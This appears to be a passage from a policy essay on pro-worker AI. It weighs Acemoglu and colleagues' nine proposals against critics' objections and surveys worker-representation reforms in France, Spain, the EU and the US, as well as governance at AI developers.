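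A tax on automation also requires officials to recognise automation. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps that probably use similar technology. Empowerment Companion explains to cleaners how to remove a grease stain and checks the finished job with a camera. Amazon uses the other app to hire, monitor and dismiss its Flex delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only the first potentially good for workers, because the employers want different things from the apps. A tax inspector could not see that difference in the software, but the people who use it every day could.

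### Nine proposals for pro-worker AI

Taxes and compensation change what a company pays for the tools on offer. Acemoglu and colleagues also want to change which tools exist, and propose nine policies for the United States:

- **Health care and education.** Government insurance pays 43 per cent of US health spending, and public money pays for 92 per cent of spending on schools, so the government could encourage AI that helps nurses and teachers do more. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to spread electronic records from about 10 per cent of hospitals to nearly all of them in less than ten years.
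- **Experts in government.** A central team would advise the agencies that buy or regulate AI.
- **Research grants.** The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. It could spend more of this on how people and AI work well together, since some combinations do worse than either alone.
- **Prizes.** Developers would compete for them, instead of building to an official specification.
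- **Equal taxes.** Hiring and training workers would face the same marginal tax rate as buying equipment or software.
- **Competition in AI.** Start-ups tend to build what the dominant companies will buy, so stricter control of mergers could make room for other business models.
- **Worker voice.** Workers would gain a say in how companies develop and use AI.
- **Protection of expertise.** People would gain more control over AI systems that developers train on their work.
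- **Looser licensing.** Nurse practitioners with good AI tools, for example, could take on more of doctors' tasks.

Acemoglu and colleagues give worker voice only one paragraph. They say that formal ways for workers to take part could be valuable, and mention unions and safety rules on untested AI and intrusive monitoring, but do not choose between works councils, board seats and collective bargaining. Worker voice addresses one of their main worries, that managers avoid tools that make their staff harder to replace. Workers have a different interest, but they need to ask for those tools before management chooses a product. Most works councils in the Weizenbaum Institute's survey had no part in planning new technology, so a right to join earlier might affect which tools firms choose more than a stronger veto at the end would.

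The proposal on expertise could also give workers bargaining power. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that few people would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them. If the call centre wanted to train its AI agent on recordings of its best employees, and those employees had rights over the recordings, they could ask for a share of the savings or for retraining. In Germany, employers need the works council's consent to use monitoring devices, and this rule probably already covers such recordings. But a company that buys a finished agent from a supplier needs no recordings of its own.

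### Is there a market failure to correct?

The economist Joshua Gans argues that the idea of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. Acemoglu and colleagues want technology that expands workers' capabilities and makes their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. When schools taught everyone to read, people who could already read lost their advantage. Universal education would therefore have mixed effects on workers, yet Gans doubts that any of them would call it anti-worker.

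This is a good objection to the label but not a full contradiction. A skill can spread and still gain value if demand for it grows faster than the number of people who have it, as happened for electricians who learned to install computer networks. Acemoglu and colleagues also say in a note that pro-worker technology and socially desirable technology are not always the same. Mass literacy, for example, could be bad for scribes but very good for society. If so, a government that promotes only pro-worker tools will sometimes turn down better ones.

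Gans also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which tools are pro-worker. An AI assistant that suggests lesson plans might lead schools to hire more teachers, or let people with less training do the teaching. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from a US think tank that favours free markets, adds the example of cash machines, which were expected to replace bank tellers. They made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

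His third point is that economists should begin by finding out what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, and that the nine proposals are a "laundry list" with no clear link to any such failure. Some of the reasons for over-automation answer him better than others:

- **Worker rents** are a clear case, and Acemoglu and colleagues do name them. The wage overstates what the worker could produce elsewhere, though the size of the rents is uncertain.
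- **Taxes** distort prices too, although the cause is the government and not the market. The proposal for equal taxes follows directly from this, if the estimates of the tax rates and of how savers respond are right.
- **Limits on borrowing** are a recognised market failure, but income support would correct them more directly than a choice of technology. AEI itself supports stronger safety nets and training.
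- **Lost demand** is much like pollution, since rivals bear a cost that the company does not pay. But nobody has tested the model against data.
- **Common ownership** gives companies a reason to hold down local wages with machines, and there is some evidence for it in patents.
- **Developers' habits and beliefs** are the weakest case. Acemoglu and colleagues blame the business models of large AI companies and a vision of AI that outperforms people at everything. Neither means that a price is wrong, and both could simply reflect what customers want.

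Some prices are therefore probably wrong, but Gans has a point that much of the list does little to correct them. Officials can correct a price without deciding which AI tools are good, but prizes, grants and government experts involve such decisions, so they need some other justification. There is one for schools and public health insurance, where the government is already paying and has to decide what it wants for the money.

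AEI also argues that officials lack the detailed knowledge to pick technologies, while businesses have more direct knowledge of the work. That is a reason to be careful about central planning, but it does not count against worker voice in the same way, because cleaners and mechanics have more direct knowledge of the work than their managers do. Freeman and Lazear's case for works councils rests on this knowledge.

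### Proposals in France and Spain

Two reports in 2026 proposed more power for workers in company decisions. In June the French government's planning commission, the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan (HCSP), published options for worker directors. According to HCSP's *Comment associer les salariés aux décisions stratégiques des entreprises ?* (2026), a quarter of more than 600 French boards had at least one in 2022. It describes three levels of reform:

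1. Keep the present law, but give worker directors more training, more time and better access to board committees.
2. Extend the law to more companies, or give workers a larger share of the seats.
3. Agree on a minimum right to representation across the EU, so that companies can no longer use European company law to avoid national rules.

HCSP argues for these changes more on the grounds of democracy at work, and does not claim that they would make companies more productive. It cites a 2014 count of 26 German studies, of which nine linked worker directors to better performance, nine found no link, four found worse performance and four found mixed results. It treats AI as a reason to connect boards with workplace committees, because AI is both a strategic choice and a change in daily work. It suggests that worker directors sit in on the committees as observers.

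In a column, the economist Philippe Askenazy expects the Socialists to propose worker directors in companies with 500 employees or more for the 2027 elections, and La France insoumise to propose giving workers between a third and half of board votes. Lowering the threshold from 1,000 employees to 500 would probably not change automation much, since the last reduction had almost no measurable effect on capital intensity. Giving workers half the votes would be a much larger change, and there is little evidence on its effects.

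The Spanish report deals with AI directly. The labour ministry set up a committee of thirteen experts in 2025 to work out how to fulfil a promise of democracy at work in the constitution, according to LSE's *Dr Benjamin Braun co-authors report on economic democracy for Spanish government* (2026). The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work's *Towards a right to shape AI* (2026) summarises its proposals on AI:

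- Works councils could approve, change or veto any AI system that affects the content or organisation of work.
- European Works Councils, which represent workers in more than 1,000 multinational companies, would share decisions on AI with the board. A system would need a majority in both bodies, so a board that voted unanimously for an AI agent could not introduce it if the council voted against.
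- Workers would get a third of board seats in companies with 50 to 1,000 employees, and half in larger ones.
- Governments would score companies on how much say and ownership workers have, and link the score to tax rates, subsidies and public contracts.

A veto would remove an odd feature of German law, which gives works councils more power over an assistant that records what employees say than over an AI agent that replaces them. But it would also create a greater risk of hold-up than any rule researchers have studied, because workers could block a system after the company had paid to develop it, then ask for more in return for approving it. The committee instead expects shared decisions to build trust and make technology easier to introduce. Requiring approval early in the project, before the company has spent much, would reduce the risk of hold-up.

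The committee cites Germany as a model for giving workers half the board seats, but in German companies outside coal, iron and steel, shareholders' representatives have the tie-breaking vote. The committee also wants workers to own part of their companies. Ara, a Catalan newspaper, reports a proposal for them to own at least 2 per cent of the shares in companies with 25 or more employees.

By March 2026 the ministry was negotiating with unions but not with employers' associations, according to Ara's *The workers know the business better* (2026). The conservative Popular Party and the far-right Vox then together won a majority in the election of 29 November (Euronews, *Spain's Popular Party wins election, secures majority with far-right Vox*, 2026), so the proposals are unlikely to become Spanish law soon.

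### Rules on algorithms and on reporting layoffs

EU law is moving faster on how companies use software to manage workers than on whether they replace workers with software. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps. The directive gives these workers the right to know about automated systems, to challenge important decisions and to have a person review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

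The European Commission plans a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management for other workers. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that at the end of November, Commission vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. Aloisi and De Stefano, both labour lawyers, want the act to require risk assessments and independent human review, and to hold employers responsible for software they buy. They also want unions to bargain over how these systems are designed and introduced, since workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it arrives. They cite an OECD experiment in three German companies, where consulting workers improved job quality and kept the productivity gains.

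A company could follow all of these rules and still replace a team. Human review protects a driver from unfair dismissal by an algorithm, but does not help if the company no longer needs drivers. Bargaining over a system's design comes closer to influencing whether AI replaces workers, because the design determines which tasks people keep.

Legislators in the United States have focused on collecting information about AI's effect on jobs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that give notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a cause. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs, and jobs left unfilled because of AI, to the Department of Labor. Counting unfilled jobs matters because much of the effect of robots in Germany fell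 on people whom plants did not hire, and layoff figures don't include them.

Requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI would not change the cost of automation, so it would probably have little direct effect on automation's pace or direction. The reports would mainly be useful as evidence of AI's effect on jobs, but companies would still decide whether to attribute a layoff to AI. A report on which AI systems a company introduced and how many people did the work before and after would be easier to check.

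### Few workplaces have representatives

Works-council rights help only workers who have a council. In Germany, councils cover about 40 per cent of workers, but a survey by the German Economic Institute found them in only about 10 per cent of companies. About a quarter of workplaces in the EU had any form of worker representation in 2019. In Spain, 34.4 per cent of private-sector employees voted in works-council elections in 2015, according to worker-participation.eu. Workers in the United States have no general right to a council, and few in the private sector have a union agreement.

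Worker directors are also becoming rarer where the law is strongest. HCSP cites figures by the researcher Sebastian Sick on the 1,084 German companies that had more than 2,000 employees in 2022. Workers should hold half the seats on these companies' supervisory boards, but they did so at only 656 companies, or 60.5 per cent, down from 67 per cent in 2017. Of the rest, 256 seem to have avoided the rule legally, and 172 seem to ignore it.

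A company can legally avoid having worker directors by becoming a European Company, a form under EU law, before it reaches the national size thresholds that require them. Workers keep the board rights they had when the company converted, but they don't gain new ones as it grows. A German company with 300 employees and no worker directors could convert, grow to 5,000 employees and still have none. The EU is now planning a "28th regime", a set of company rules that would exist alongside the 27 national ones. In the foreword to Lafuente's *Revisiting worker representation on boards* (2025), the European trade union leader Isabelle Schömann warns that it could bypass national systems of representation.

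AI could reduce coverage further, because most of these rights depend on the number of employees. Under the Spanish proposal, a company with 1,050 employees that automated 60 jobs would fall below 1,000, and its workers' share of the board would drop from half to a third. A threshold that also counted sales, or the number of employees over the past ten years, would avoid this.

Representatives also speak only for the people who elect them. If a bank replaces an outside call centre with an AI agent, the displaced workers work for another company, and the bank's council may not object. The Spanish committee would require large companies to identify everyone who works for them through suppliers, with the aim of including these workers in representation too. The committee is especially concerned with people in poorer countries who prepare data for AI.

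### Rivals outside the rules

A company that automates less because of its workers may lose business to a competitor that automates more. As in the seven-company example, a rule can raise profits if it binds every competitor and lower them if it binds only a few.

This is an argument for rules that cover a whole industry, either by law or through agreements between unions and employers' associations. An EU-wide minimum right, the third of HCSP's options, would stop companies from choosing a legal form to escape the rule, but it would not bind competitors in the United States or China. This problem is smaller for restaurants, clinics and other services that have to be near their customers, and larger for software, call centres and translation, where AI is already widely used and the work can easily move abroad.

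Rules that only determine who bears the loss put companies at less of a disadvantage. Wage insurance funded by general taxation, for example, costs a company nothing extra whether it keeps or replaces a worker. It also leaves the number of displaced workers unchanged.

### The companies that build AI

Most works councils deal with companies that buy AI, so they have no say in what developers build. Acemoglu and colleagues expect large developers to keep favouring automation, because these firms have built their sales and skills around it and tools that help workers could compete with their main products.

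Some AI developers are public benefit corporations. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI turned its business into one in 2025, under the control of a non-profit foundation. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This requirement is stronger than American statutes that only permit directors to consider workers' interests, and workers gained very little from those statutes when their companies were sold. But only shareholders can sue to enforce the requirement, so a worker displaced by AI at a customer's call centre cannot.

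A company's stated benefit may also encourage automation. OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence for the benefit of humanity, and defines such intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its directors could replace a great deal of human work and sincerely believe they were fulfilling the company's mission.

Worker directors at the developers would probably not change this either, because they would represent engineers and sales staff, whose pay depends on selling the technology. The Spanish committee proposes public and citizen-led investment funds to support employee ownership in European AI companies, but employee owners would have the same interest in sales.

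Customers can influence developers more directly by refusing to buy. Suppose a developer has 100 clients and can afford to build only one product, either an AI agent that replaces staff and earns 10 per client or an assistant that helps staff and earns 9. Without any rules, it builds the agent and earns 1,000 instead of 900. If 30 of the clients have a works council with a veto, and half of these councils refuse the agent, only 85 clients buy it and the developer earns 850. The developer then builds the assistant, and the 70 clients without a council get it too. If the agent earned 12 per client, it would bring in 1,020 despite the refusals, and the developer would still build it.
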